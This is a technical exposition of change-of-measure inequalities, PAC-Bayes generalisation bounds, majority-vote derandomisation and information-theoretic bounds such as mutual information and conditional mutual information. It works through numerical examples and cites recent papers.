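Ohnishi and Honorio (2020) derive this form and others in *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities*. The case p = 2 is the chi-squared bound. When f has more moments, p can be larger and a closer to 1, so the bound allows larger density ratios. The first factor is closely related to the Rényi divergence of order a, ln(E_P[w^a])/(a − 1), which approaches the KL divergence as a falls to 1.

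When f lies in an interval of length 1, its average under Q exceeds its average under P by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between P and Q in the probability of any event. When we know only that f is non-negative and what its mean is under P, its average under Q is at most that mean times the largest value of w.

The table compares these measures on the rare-event example and on the 10,000 coins, where Q makes each coin land heads with probability 50.71%. The true rise for the coins is 0.71 points.

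| What we bound under P | Measure of distance | Rare event | Coins | Largest rise allowed for the coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of f | Total variation | 0.01 | 0.52 | 52 points |
| Exponential moments | KL | 0.082 | 1.0 | 0.71 points |
| Fourth central moment | Average of \|w − 1\|^(4/3) | 0.22 | 1.5 | 0.9 points |
| Variance | Chi-squared | 100 | 6.4 | 1.3 points |
| Mean of a non-negative f | Largest density ratio | 10,000 | about 10^61 | no useful limit |

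The chi-squared bound is within a factor of two for these coins, but it gets worse quickly as Q moves away. If the coins land heads 52.2% of the time, the KL divergence is 10 nats and its bound is still almost exact, at 2.2 percentage points. The chi-squared divergence is then nearly 500 million, and its bound on the fraction of heads exceeds 100, although a fraction is at most 1. In general the chi-squared divergence is at least exp(KL) − 1, so the divergence term may be exponentially larger without exponential moments. This is a strong reason to prefer the KL divergence when the tails allow it.

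The total variation row has a measure of distance that is never more than 1 and makes the strongest assumption about f in the table, yet its limit is far too loose for the coins. It uses only the range of f, which does not reflect the fact that the fraction of heads almost never strays more than two percentage points from one half. Only a bound that uses the moments of f under P can take this concentration into account.

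Each of these distances, except the Rényi divergence and the largest ratio, is the average under P of some convex function of w. For every divergence of this form, Agrawal and Horel construct a counterpart of K that gives exactly the smallest divergence for a given change in the average of f. The pairing of each divergence with its own kind of tail condition therefore doesn't depend on the method of proof.

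### Bounds on the probability of an event

A high-probability guarantee needs a bound on an event, such as a generalisation gap above 3%, rather than on an average. Suppose we know P(A) and a divergence, and want to limit Q(A). One way is to let f be 1 on A and 0 elsewhere. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality then gives, for every c > 0,

Q(A) ≤ (KL(Q,P) + ln(1 + P(A)(e^c − 1)))/c.

Setting c = ln(1/P(A)) and rounding up yields a form that is easier to remember:

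Q(A) ≤ (KL(Q,P) + ln 2)/ln(1/P(A)).

For the rare event this simpler form gives 5.6%, while the best c, which is 9.22, gives the true value of 1%.

Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, derive event bounds for a wide range of divergences from the data processing inequality, by which processing an outcome cannot increase the divergence between the two distributions it may have come from. They apply it to the processing that records only whether A happened. The recorded result has a Bernoulli distribution with parameter Q(A) if the outcome came from Q and P(A) if it came from P, so the divergence between these two Bernoulli distributions is at most the divergence between Q and P.

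The reason is convexity. Take any divergence that averages a convex function phi of w under P. The average of w over the outcomes in A is Q(A)/P(A), and a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. Replacing w by its average inside A, and likewise outside A, can therefore only lower the divergence:

D(Q,P) ≥ P(A) · phi(Q(A)/P(A)) + (1 − P(A)) · phi((1 − Q(A))/(1 − P(A))).

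To get a bound, choose phi and solve for Q(A). For the KL divergence the condition is kl(Q(A), P(A)) ≤ KL(Q,P), with the same two-coin divergence kl that gives tight limits for a test set. For the chi-squared divergence it is

Q(A) ≤ P(A) + sqrt(P(A)(1 − P(A)) · chi²(Q,P)).

Earlier papers had proved these two bounds. For several other members of the family, including the power divergences that correspond to p-th moments, the new bounds are tighter than the best earlier ones.

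Formulas like Donsker and Varadhan's express a divergence as the largest value of some expression over all functions f. Liu and colleagues prove that if we allow only functions with one value on A and another off it, the largest value is exactly the divergence between the two coins, so no other function of this kind can improve the bound. The bound is also the best possible for anyone who knows only P(A) and the divergence. They cannot rule out a Q that rescales P by one factor inside A and another outside, as in the rare-event example, and any such Q has the same divergence from P as its coin has from P's coin.

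How well a concentration inequality carries over to another distribution depends heavily on which divergence is bounded. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that 10,000 fair coins show at least 53% heads to exp(−18), about 1.5 in 100 million. Call this event A, and suppose P(A) equals that limit. A distribution Q with a KL divergence of 1 nat from P can still give A a probability of 7%, but one with a chi-squared divergence of 6.4 can give it at most 0.03%. As the number of coins n grows, the KL bound falls only in proportion to 1/n. The chi-squared bound falls exponentially, though at half the original rate because it depends on the square root of P(A). If the density ratio of Q to P never exceeds some number M, then Q(A) is at most M · P(A), and the bound keeps the full exponential rate.

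Liu and colleagues also improve an older inequality that information theorists call the strong converse lemma. For a threshold gamma, the lemma bounds Q(A) by gamma · P(A) plus the probability, under Q, that w exceeds gamma. Their version replaces that probability with the average, under P, of the amount by which w exceeds gamma, counting zero where it does not. This accounts for how far w lies above the threshold as well as how often. In the rare-event example with gamma = 5,000, the old lemma gives 1.5% and the new one gives 1%, which is exact.

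The final guarantee can be loose even when this step is exact. Turning an event bound into a limit on a predictor's risk requires a value for the divergence, which is often hard to bound well. Liu and colleagues also leave open which of their bounds is best for algorithms used in practice.

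## How does a reference distribution give guarantees for learned predictors?

The outcomes are now predictors. P is a distribution over predictors that is fixed before the sample is seen, and Q is one that may depend on the sample in any way. PAC-Bayes theory, which John Shawe-Taylor, Robert Williamson and David McAllester began in the late 1990s, calls P the prior and Q the posterior. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but van Erven (2014) notes in *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* that the prior need not express anyone's beliefs and that the theorems hold however we choose the two distributions. A poor prior only makes the guarantee looser.

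A learner usually returns one predictor, not a distribution over predictors. But we could, for example, randomise a threshold rule by drawing its threshold from a distribution Q over a narrow interval each time a new patient arrives. The theory bounds the error rate of this randomised rule, E_Q[R], which is the population risk averaged over Q.

### The derivation in five steps

1. Fix a predictor h and a number lambda > 0. The n differences R(h) − L_i are independent, average zero and lie in an interval of length 1. Hoeffding's lemma, applied to each difference with lambda/n, shows that the average of exp(lambda(R(h) − R_emp(h))) over samples is at most exp(lambda²/(8n)).
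2. This limit is the same for every h, so it still holds after we average over h drawn from P.
3. Swap the two averages. For each sample, let W be the average of exp(lambda(R(h) − R_emp(h))) over h drawn from P. Because P ignores the sample, the order of averaging doesn't matter, and the mean of W over samples is at most exp(lambda²/(8n)).
4. Apply Markov's inequality to W. With probability at least 1 − delta over samples, W is at most exp(lambda²/(8n))/delta.
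5. Change measure with the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, taking f = lambda(R − R_emp). For every Q, lambda(E_Q[R] − E_Q[R_emp]) ≤ KL(Q,P) + ln W.

Inserting the limit on W and dividing by lambda gives

E_Q[R] ≤ E_Q[R_emp] + (KL(Q,P) + ln(1/delta))/lambda + lambda/(8n).

Alquier traces this form to Olivier Catoni. Chance affects whether the inequality holds only through W, which does not depend on Q. So on every sample where W is small enough, the inequality holds for all posteriors at once, and the learner can search among them without limit.

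The swap in step 3 fails if P has seen the data. Suppose P puts all its weight on the memorising program for the current sample, which has an empirical risk of 0 and a population risk of 50%. Hoeffding's lemma still holds for each fixed program, but W now always refers to the program that memorised the sample at hand, so it equals exp(lambda/2) every time. With n = 10,000 and lambda = 490, that is about 10^106, whereas the derivation needs the mean of W to be at most 20. (A developer can still build P from some of the records if only the others count towards R_emp and n.)

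### Why lambda comes first

The best lambda is sqrt(8n(KL(Q,P) + ln(1/delta))), which depends on the data through Q. But the bound can fail on different samples for different values of lambda, so choosing lambda after seeing the data exposes us to all of these failures. We therefore have to fix lambda in advance, and a poor choice can make the bound much looser. With n = 10,000 and delta = 0.05, the best lambda is 490 if the divergence is zero and 2,870 if it is 100 nats. If we choose 490 and the divergence turns out to be 100 nats, the margin is about 22 percentage points, compared with about 7 for the best lambda.

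A grid of lambda values solves most of the problem. We fix k values beforehand and allow each a failure probability of delta/k, which replaces ln(1/delta) by ln(k/delta). Using the ten powers of e between 1 and 10,000 adds ln 10, or 2.3 nats. The nearest of them is usually within a factor of 1.65 of the best lambda, which widens the margin by at most 13%. The margins are then 1.8 points at zero divergence and 7.3 points at 100 nats. A grid of all whole numbers up to 10,000 adds 9.2 nats and gives margins of 2.5 and 7.5 points.

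### What it adds to the union bound

If Q puts all its weight on a single predictor h, then KL(Q,P) = ln(1/P(h)). With a uniform prior over K candidates and the best lambda, the PAC-Bayes margin is sqrt(ln(K/delta)/(2n)), the same as the union bound's. When the prior weights are unequal, the union bound is slightly better because, as Van Erven shows, it can use a different lambda for each predictor, chosen from P(h) alone before the data arrive.

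The guarantee is tighter when the posterior Q spreads its weight over several good candidates. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates do almost equally well on the sample. If Q puts all its weight on one of them, the complexity term is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, and the margin is 2.2 points. Spreading Q evenly over the hundred reduces the term to ln 10, or 2.3 nats, and the margin to 1.6 points.

With infinitely many candidates and a continuous prior P, we have to spread Q over a range of thresholds, because a single threshold has probability zero under P and its divergence is infinite. Suppose a marker ranges from 0 to 100, P is uniform over that range, and Q is uniform over an interval of length 1 around the best threshold. The divergence is then ln 100, and the grid of ten lambdas gives a margin of 2.3 points, compared with 5.5 points when we count the error patterns of the whole class. If the patients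 are spread evenly over the range, a threshold drawn from Q disagrees with the central one on about 0.25% of them, so it adds at most 0.25 points to the error rate.

### The Gibbs posterior

Since the bound holds for every Q, we can choose the Q that minimises it. Let Z be the average of exp(−lambda·R_emp(h)) over h drawn from P. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality, applied to −R_emp, shows that the sum of the two terms that depend on Q, E_Q[R_emp] + KL(Q,P)/lambda, is at least −(ln Z)/lambda. The sum equals this minimum only when Q is the Gibbs posterior, which multiplies the prior weight of each h by exp(−lambda·R_emp(h))/Z. As lambda goes to zero, the Gibbs posterior approaches the prior, and as lambda grows, it concentrates on the predictors with the fewest training errors. Alquier warns that a bad lambda does more harm here than in a bound for an ordinary learner, because it worsens the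 predictor as well as the guarantee.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues give an example with two predictors and 500 records. One predictor makes no errors on the sample and the other errs on half of it. The prior gives each a weight of one half, so the prior's average empirical risk is 25%. With lambda = 100, the Gibbs posterior gives the bad predictor a weight of about exp(−50), and KL(Q,P) is almost exactly ln 2. The guarantee is

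0 + (0.693 + 2.996)/100 + 100/4,000 = 0.062.

If we replace the prior with one that puts all its weight on a third predictor, with an empirical risk of 10%, the average empirical risk improves. But any posterior with a finite divergence must equal this prior, so the guarantee is 0.100 + 0.030 + 0.025 = 0.155. The average risk of a prior is therefore a poor measure of its usefulness. Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove, for most PAC-Bayes bounds in the literature, that the best achievable guarantee depends only on how the prior distributes its weight over values of the empirical risk. This is clear for the bound above, where the best guarantee depends on P only through Z.

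This also shows how much weight a prior must put on good predictors. To certify a risk of 10% from 10,000 records with this bound, the prior must give a total weight of at least about exp(−197), or 10^−86, to predictors with training error below 10%. In a model with very many parameters, the good predictors may receive even less weight than this.

It can be hard to draw predictors from the Gibbs posterior of a complicated model, so people often restrict Q to normal distributions. If P is normal with mean zero and standard deviation sigma for each of d parameters, and Q is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, then

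KL(Q,P) = |m|²/(2 sigma²) + (d/2)(s²/sigma² − 1 + 2 ln(sigma/s)).

The first term grows with distance from the prior's centre and the second with precision. Specifying a parameter ten times more precisely adds about 2.3 nats to the divergence. A rule with 100 weights, each about sigma in size and fixed to within sigma/10, has a divergence of 231 nats. With lambda = 4,300 the margin is 10.8 points, while counting error patterns gave 34.8 points for linear rules on 100 markers. The 10.8 points are added to the training error of the rule with its weights randomly perturbed, which may be higher than that of the original rule.

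### Sharper forms

Hoeffding's lemma is wasteful when the risk is small, as it was for test sets. The remedy is to run the same five steps with n·kl(R_emp(h), R(h)) in place of lambda(R(h) − R_emp(h)), where kl is the divergence between two coins. This needs a limit on the average of exp(n·kl(R_emp(h), R(h))) over samples. Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, proves that it is at most 2 sqrt(n) for n ≥ 8. Because kl is convex, we can also move the average over Q inside it, which gives

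kl(E_Q[R_emp], E_Q[R]) ≤ (KL(Q,P) + ln(2 sqrt(n)/delta))/n.

Matthias Seeger and John Langford had proved an earlier version, with ln(2n) in place of ln(2 sqrt(n)) and n − 1 in place of n. Maurer points out that for n = 10,000, the improvement lowers the failure probability from 1 in 100 to below 1 in 10,000 for the same numerical limit. For right-or-wrong losses the average is also at least sqrt(n), so this method of proof can't remove the logarithmic term, and Maurer did not know whether another method could.

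Since kl(q, p) is at least 2(p − q)², the KL form implies

E_Q[R] ≤ E_Q[R_emp] + sqrt((KL(Q,P) + ln(2 sqrt(n)/delta))/(2n)).

The margin is 2.0 points when the divergence is zero and 7.4 points when it is 100 nats, and there is no lambda to choose. McAllester's original bound for general sets of predictors has the same form with larger constants, and gives margins of 4.1 and 8.2 points at these divergences.

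The square root discards most of the benefit of the KL form when the training error is low. Two other consequences keep more of it. Let B be the right-hand side of the KL form. Tolstikhin and Seldin's bound is

E_Q[R] ≤ E_Q[R_emp] + sqrt(2B·E_Q[R_emp]) + 2B,

which shrinks like 1/n when the training error is zero, apart from the logarithm. Thiemann and co-authors use a parameter c between 0 and 2:

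E_Q[R] ≤ E_Q[R_emp]/(1 − c/2) + B/(c(1 − c/2)).

Here we can choose c after seeing the data, because the KL form implies the inequality for every c at once. Lamb and colleagues use the same property in their work on language-model judges when they tune the free parameter of their bound on the sample that certifies the judge. They also choose among model configurations on that sample, which loosens the bound only through the bits needed to record their choice.

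Catoni proved a second bound that replaces Hoeffding's lemma by the exact exponential moment of a right-or-wrong loss. With a = lambda/n,

E_Q[R] ≤ (1 − exp(−a·E_Q[R_emp] − (KL(Q,P) + ln(1/delta))/n))/(1 − exp(−a)).

Its lambda must be fixed beforehand. The table lists the limits on E_Q[R] for n = 10,000, delta = 0.05 and E_Q[R_emp] = 2%.

| Bound | KL(Q,P) = 0 | KL(Q,P) = 100 nats |
|---|---|---|
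| McAllester | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Square-root consequence of the KL form | 4.0% | 9.4% |
| Catoni's first bound, ten values of lambda | 3.8% | 9.3% |
| Tolstikhin and Seldin | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Thiemann and co-authors, best c | 2.7% | 5.4% |
| Seeger–Maurer KL form | 2.6% | 4.8% |
| Catoni's second bound, if we had guessed the best lambda | 2.4% | 4.7% |

The last row needs lambda = 1,700 in one column and 8,800 in the other, so the KL form is safer. It lowers the guarantee from 6.2% to 1.5% in the example with two predictors.

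Graded losses with little spread allow a further improvement. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, includes an "unexpected Bernstein" inequality, which uses the average squared loss. For a between 0 and 1, let c(a) = −ln(1 − a) − a. For every loss L in [0,1], exp(−aL − c(a)L²) is at most 1 − aL. The average of 1 − aL is 1 − a·R(h), which is at most exp(−a·R(h)), so exp(a(R(h) − L) − c(a)L²) has a mean of at most 1. This quantity can take the place of Hoeffding's lemma in step 1. With k values of a fixed in advance, the result is

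E_Q[R] ≤ E_Q[R_emp] + (c(a)/a)·V + (KL(Q,P) + ln(k/delta))/(an),

where V is the average squared loss on the sample, also averaged over Q. If the losses have mean 0.02 and standard deviation 0.03, V is 0.0013. At a divergence of 100 nats, with ten values of a that include 0.9, the limit is 3.4%, compared with 4.8% from the KL form.

Jang and colleagues apply the betting method by assigning a gambler to each predictor h. The gambler starts with wealth 1 and bets on the losses of h in a game that is fair if their mean is R(h). One strategy always ends with at least about 1/sqrt(pi·n) times the wealth of the best constant stake in hindsight. In a fair game the gambler's expected wealth is 1, and it remains 1 when averaged over predictors drawn from P. A change of measure then shows that, with probability at least 1 − delta, the average over Q of the logarithm of the best constant stake's wealth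 is at most KL(Q,P) + ln(sqrt(pi·n)/delta), up to a negligible correction.

The bound holds for all sample sizes at once. At n = 10,000, its factor sqrt(pi·n) is 177, compared with 200 in Maurer's bound. McAllester's, Maurer's and the empirical Bernstein bounds all follow from it up to constants, so a user need not divide delta among them. In the experiments of Jang and colleagues, on small synthetic problems, it was consistently tighter than its competitors. Its drawback is that the limit on E_Q[R] comes from a numerical optimisation, and nobody has found a formula for the best posterior, which may not be the Gibbs posterior.

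### From a randomised predictor to a single one

All these bounds concern a classifier that draws a new predictor from Q for every case. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote*, object that a patient needs a single, reproducible diagnosis. The guarantee does not automatically carry over to one predictor drawn from Q and used for every case, because a posterior with an average risk of 5% may give a tenth of its weight to predictors that err half the time.

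A different change of measure gives a guarantee for a single draw. The average of a non-negative function g under P is at least the average of g(h)·P(h)/Q(h) under Q. If we take g(h) = exp(lambda(R(h) − R_emp(h))) and apply Markov's inequality to the sample and the draw together, we get, with probability at least 1 − delta over both,

R(h) ≤ R_emp(h) + (ln(Q(h)/P(h)) + ln(1/delta))/lambda + lambda/(8n).

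The log ratio averages to KL(Q,P) over draws, so the typical penalty is the same. But because Q now enters before Markov's inequality, the guarantee no longer covers all posteriors at once. It applies only to the posterior that a previously fixed algorithm produces from the sample, as *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) explains. That paper also proposes replacing the log ratio with the Rényi divergence, so that the penalty does not depend on which predictor is drawn. Bastian and colleagues find this version generally more stable as a training objective. However, for Rényi order 2 and n = 10,000, the other terms in the KL-type bound increase from 8.3 to 16.4 nats.

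Averaging the predictions is another way to get a deterministic rule. If the loss is convex in the prediction, as squared error is, the averaged predictor has risk at most E_Q[R], so every bound on E_Q[R] also applies to it. For smooth losses that are not convex, *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) derives the exact penalty for replacing the random predictor with the one at the mean of Q.

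The right-or-wrong loss used in classification is not convex in this way. The usual deterministic rule is the majority vote, which returns the answer with the largest total weight under Q. Let w be the total weight under Q of the predictors that err on a given case. The vote can err only if w is at least 1/2, and the mean of w is E_Q[R], so by Markov's inequality the vote's risk is at most 2·E_Q[R]. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) notes that this factor of two is tight only in the worst case, and that the vote usually does better than the randomised classifier.

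Higher moments of w help here as they did for sample averages. The average of w² is the probability that two predictors drawn independently from Q both err, and Markov's inequality for w² bounds the vote's risk by four times that probability. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) instead uses the one-sided Chebyshev inequality to get the C-bound, which applies when E_Q[R] is below 1/2. The table compares the bounds for a large number of voters, each with a risk of 20%.

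| Limit on the vote's risk | All voters err on the same cases | Errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Factor two | 40% | 40% |
| Four times the joint error | 80% | 16% |
| C-bound | 64% | 0% |
| True risk of the vote | 20% | almost 0% |

Bastian and colleagues state that the C-bound is the tightest of the three when two random voters disagree at least as often as a single random voter errs. Otherwise, the factor-two bound is the tightest. We also have to estimate the joint error from the sample, which a PAC-Bayes bound for pairs of predictors does with twice the divergence term.

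Because these conversions are loose, *Learning Stochastic Majority Votes by Minimizing a PAC-Bayes Generalization Bound* (2021) takes a more direct approach. It treats each set of voting weights as a predictor and puts the prior and posterior over sets of weights. The KL form then bounds the risk of a randomly drawn majority vote, with no factor of two. For two classes and weights drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, the expected error has an exact formula, so a learner can minimise the bound directly. The resulting predictor is still random because it draws new weights for every case. Bastian and colleagues remove this randomness by applying the single-draw theorem to the weights. The developer draws one set of weights, keeps it, and has a certificate for that vote. In their experiments, these certificates were competitive with those for the random version and much tighter than those from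 the conversions in the table.

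## What is guaranteed when a predictor carries little information about its training data?

A PAC-Bayes bound compares two distributions over predictors. We can also compare two distributions over pairs of a sample S and a predictor W. Under the first, W is the predictor that the learner returned for S. Under the second, W is the predictor that the same learner returned for an independent sample. W is then independent of S, so its empirical risk on S concentrates around its population risk, as it does for a predictor fixed in advance.

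The mutual information I(W;S) between the predictor W and the training data S is the KL divergence of their joint distribution from the product of their marginals. It is zero if the learner ignores its data, and at most ln K if the learner chooses among K predictors.

### The average gap

Suppose the loss of each fixed predictor on a random record is sub-Gaussian with variance factor sigma². For independent W and S, the gap R(W) − R_emp(W) then has mean zero and is sub-Gaussian with variance factor sigma²/n. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality with the best lambda carries this over to the predictor trained on S:

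|E[R(W) − R_emp(W)]| ≤ sqrt(2 sigma² I(W;S)/n).

For losses in [0,1], sigma is at most 1/2, so with n = 10,000 and I(W;S) = 100 nats, the average gap is at most 7.1 percentage points.

In *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, Russo and Zou (2015) proved this for an analyst who picks one of finitely many results to report. In one of their examples, a researcher measures 2,000 genes in 1,000 people and reports the gene that correlates best with weight change. The correlation will usually be weaker in a new group of people, and the bound limits the expected drop. If the analyst reports the largest of m independent normal estimates, the choice carries ln m nats of information and the bound is sqrt(2 ln m) standard deviations. For m = 1,000, the bound is 3.7 and the true bias is 3.2, and the ratio of the two approaches 1 as m grows. In *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization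 capability of learning algorithms*, Xu and Raginsky (2017) extended the result to infinite sets of predictors.

This bound takes the data distribution into account, unlike a union bound. When the earlier learner chooses between "everyone is ill" and "everyone is healthy" in a balanced population, its choice carries ln 2 nats of information about the sample, and the bound is 0.6 percentage points, against a true average gap of 0.4. If 55% of the population is ill, the learner picks "everyone is ill" on practically every sample of 10,000, so the information and the bound are both practically zero, while the union bound is unchanged because there are still two candidates.

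A user cannot compute I(W;S), because it depends on the unknown data distribution, and has to bound it from what is known about the algorithm. PAC-Bayes theory has the same difficulty in choosing the prior P. The average of KL(Q,P) over samples equals I(W;S) plus the divergence of W's overall distribution from P, so the best prior on average is the distribution of W itself, which is also unknown. For the Gibbs posterior, Xu and Raginsky report that the average gap is at most lambda/(2n), or 2.5 points for lambda = 490.

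### From the average to a single sample

A predictor that carries an average of 100 nats of information about its training data may carry none on 95% of runs and 2,000 nats on the rest. Suppose that on those other runs the learner picks whichever of e^2,000 random guessers does best on the training data. The generalisation gap on those runs is about 30 points, although the bound on the average gap is still 7.1 points.

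Any high-probability guarantee based on I(W;S) alone has to allow for such learners. The crudest way to get one is to apply Markov's inequality to the average size of the gap. Xu and Raginsky bound that average by sqrt(2 sigma²(I(W;S) + ln 2)/n). Dividing this bound by delta gives 142 points in the example, which is vacuous.

A better way to convert the bound on the average gap into a bound for a single run uses 1/delta independent runs of the learner and a monitor that picks the run with the largest gap. The monitor's choice carries at most I(W;S)/delta + ln(2/delta) nats of information about the training data, so the bound on the average applies to it. If a single run had a large gap with probability above delta, the worst of the 1/delta runs would have one more than half the time, which would contradict the bound. The resulting margin is 63 points. The event bound for the KL divergence,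 which compares two coins, lowers this to 32. Little further improvement is possible, since the learner with the random guessers reaches 30.

Bounds with a logarithmic dependence on delta need a measure that is more sensitive to rare disclosures. Maximal leakage, written L, is one. For each W, take the largest factor by which knowing W can raise the probability of any sample. Average that factor over W and take the logarithm. For losses in [0,1],

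P(|R(W) − R_emp(W)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(L − 2nt²).

The table gives the margins for n = 10,000 when each measure equals 100 nats.

| Measure and method | delta = 0.05 | delta = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, Markov's inequality | vacuous | vacuous |
| Mutual information, monitor argument | 63 points | vacuous |
| Mutual information, event bound | 32 points | vacuous |
| Chi-squared divergence, as ln(1 + chi²) | 7.3 points | 8.0 points |
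| Maximal leakage | 7.2 points | 7.6 points |

However, a learner's leakage is usually larger than its mutual information. If the learner makes no random choices, its leakage is the logarithm of the number of predictors it could return. The leakage is therefore ln 2 for the choice between two constant predictors, even when 55% of people are ill. For the learner with the random guessers, it is about 1,997 nats.

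Liu and colleagues recover the leakage bound exactly from their change of measure and add bounds for other divergences. One of these uses chi², which is never more than e^L − 1 and can be much smaller. For learners that add normal or Laplace noise to their output, the chi-squared bound is sometimes strictly tighter than the leakage bound. They also consider approximate differential privacy, which limits how far one record can shift the probability of any output but allows a small exception. Leakage can be infinite for such learners, and of the measures Liu and colleagues compare, only the average excess of the density ratio over a threshold has an explicit and useful limit.

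The PAC-Bayes margin at 100 nats is only 7.4 points because the 100 nats are the posterior's divergence from the prior for the sample at hand. A user whose sample leads to a posterior far from the prior therefore gets a larger margin.

### Infinite information

A learner that sets its threshold halfway between two observed marker values makes W a deterministic function of S. If the marker is continuous, I(W;S) is infinite, as is the divergence of a single threshold from a continuous prior. The bound therefore gives no guarantee for this learner, even though threshold rules are one of the easiest classes in the theory.

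This does not depend on an unusual choice of algorithm. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, cite a proof that every learner that returns a threshold consistent with its data must, for some distribution on N marker values, carry information about that data of at least order ln ln N/n², which grows without limit as N does. They attribute this defect to a single continuous record containing infinite information, although revealing one record does not harm generalisation.

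Rounding the threshold to one of 1,000 permitted values limits the information to at most 6.9 nats and the average gap to at most 1.9 points, but the guarantee then covers only the rounded rule. Another remedy splits the gap into one term per record and bounds each term by the information W carries about that record alone. The average of 10,000 independent normal observations carries infinite information about the whole sample but only 0.00005 nats about any one observation, which limits the average gap to 0.5 points for a loss in [0,1]. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) shows that this version is never looser than the original, because the information about the separate records adds up to at most I(W;S).

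### A doubled sample

Steinke and Zakynthinou's remedy uses an imaginary second sample, as Vapnik and Chervonenkis did. For each of n pairs of records, a coin flip decides which one goes into the training sample. The other, the ghost, is not used in training. Conditional mutual information (CMI) is the information that W carries about the coin flips when all 2n records are known. Each flip carries ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, so CMI is at most n ln 2, and revealing one training record adds at most ln 2. CMI is also never larger than I(W;S).

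The average gap is the average difference between ghost loss and training loss. If W were independent of the coins, that difference would have mean zero and be sub-Gaussian with variance factor 1/n, as in the second-sample argument, and the usual change of measure gives

|E[R(W) − R_emp(W)]| ≤ sqrt(2 CMI/n).

At 100 nats this bound is 14 points, twice the earlier one, but unlike the earlier one it is finite for every learner. For the program that memorises its training records, CMI is 6,931 nats and the bound is vacuous, as it should be.

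Two older ideas give upper bounds on CMI. If the predictor depends on only k of the training records, CMI is at most k ln(2n), which is 99 nats for k = 10. For a class of VC dimension d, some learner that minimises the empirical risk has a CMI of at most d ln n + 2. For thresholds this is 11.2 nats, so the average gap is at most 4.7 points. If the learner also makes no training errors, a sharper bound limits its average risk to 3 CMI/n, or 0.34%. Other learners that minimise the empirical risk can have a larger CMI, because their choice among equally good predictors could encode the training data.

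Because CMI is also an average, a bound based on it still loosens when converted to a high-probability guarantee. Steinke and Zakynthinou bound the mean squared gap by (3 CMI + 2)/n. With a CMI of 100 nats and n = 10,000, applying Markov's inequality to this bound gives a margin of 78 percentage points at 95% confidence.

### Convex problems where the bounds fail

Information bounds match the best possible rates for many classification problems, so researchers hoped they would also explain gradient descent, which trains a model by repeatedly moving its parameters a small step in a direction that lowers the empirical risk. The natural test is stochastic convex optimisation, where the loss is a convex function of a parameter vector w of length at most 1 and changes by at most a fixed amount per unit change in w. In this setting, well-tuned gradient descent comes within order 1/sqrt(n) of the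 best risk, however many parameters there are.

*Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) constructs a convex problem where gradient descent's generalisation gap shrinks at that rate but the information bounds do not shrink at all. Each record is a long list of random bits. With 20 records, each list has 629 million entries, and about 600 positions are 0 in all 20 records. The loss makes gradient descent move the parameters at those positions one step away from zero, while the others stay much closer to it. Anyone who sees the parameters can identify the 600 positions and tell a training record, which is always 0 there, from a ghost, which is 0 at all of them with probability 2^−600. CMI therefore grows in proportion to n, and I(W;S) grows at least as fast as n³. The predictor still generalises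 because these steps together move w only a short distance.

Such analyses often add normal noise to the final parameters. Haghifam and colleagues prove that this fails here when the noise has equal strength in every direction. Noise strong enough to hide the 600 positions, spread over hundreds of millions of parameters, changes the loss by an amount that does not shrink with n. PAC-Bayes bounds that use this noise fail for the same reason. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) instead lets the noise in the analysis depend on the earlier course of training.

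Changing the algorithm does not help either. *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (Livni, 2023) studies a loss equal to the squared distance between w and a record with d coordinates, each equal to plus or minus 1/sqrt(d). Any learner that reaches an excess risk of order 1/sqrt(n) must, for some distribution, carry information of at least order d/n^3.5, so the information bound is vacuous when d is large enough. Information bounds were meant to improve on uniform convergence, but here the Rademacher bound for linear scores already limits the gap to order 1/sqrt(n) for all w at once, whatever d is.

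*Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) rules out CMI, the remaining option. A learner can come within eps of the best risk with about 1/eps² records, but the paper constructs a problem where every learner that does so has a CMI of at least order 1/eps² for some distribution. CMI/n then stays constant as n grows, and bounding the information record by record does not improve this. The paper also describes an adversary who can identify a constant fraction of the training records from the trained parameters.

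Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, reply that the problem comes from measuring the information in all of W. They project W at random onto a low-dimensional space, add noise, and bound the gap of W by the CMI of this compressed model plus the difference between the two models' gaps. On the problems of Attias and colleagues and of Livni, the bound shrinks like 1/sqrt(n) for every learner and every distribution, and projecting onto a single dimension is enough. They also cite two earlier replies to Haghifam and colleagues, one using compression and the other a measure of stability.

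The reply shows that information bounds can be repaired, but the repair adds little on these problems. With the loss −w·z, for w and z of length at most 1, the gap is the inner product of w with the difference between the sample mean and the population mean. It averages at most 1/sqrt(n), which takes one line to prove, whereas the new bound is 8/sqrt(n). Haghifam and colleagues had also warned about corrections of this kind. If we replace W by a constant predictor, the information is zero and the correction equals the gap we wanted to bound. The repaired bound is then useful only if we can bound the correction by other means, which Sefidgaran and colleagues do with classical concentration inequalities.

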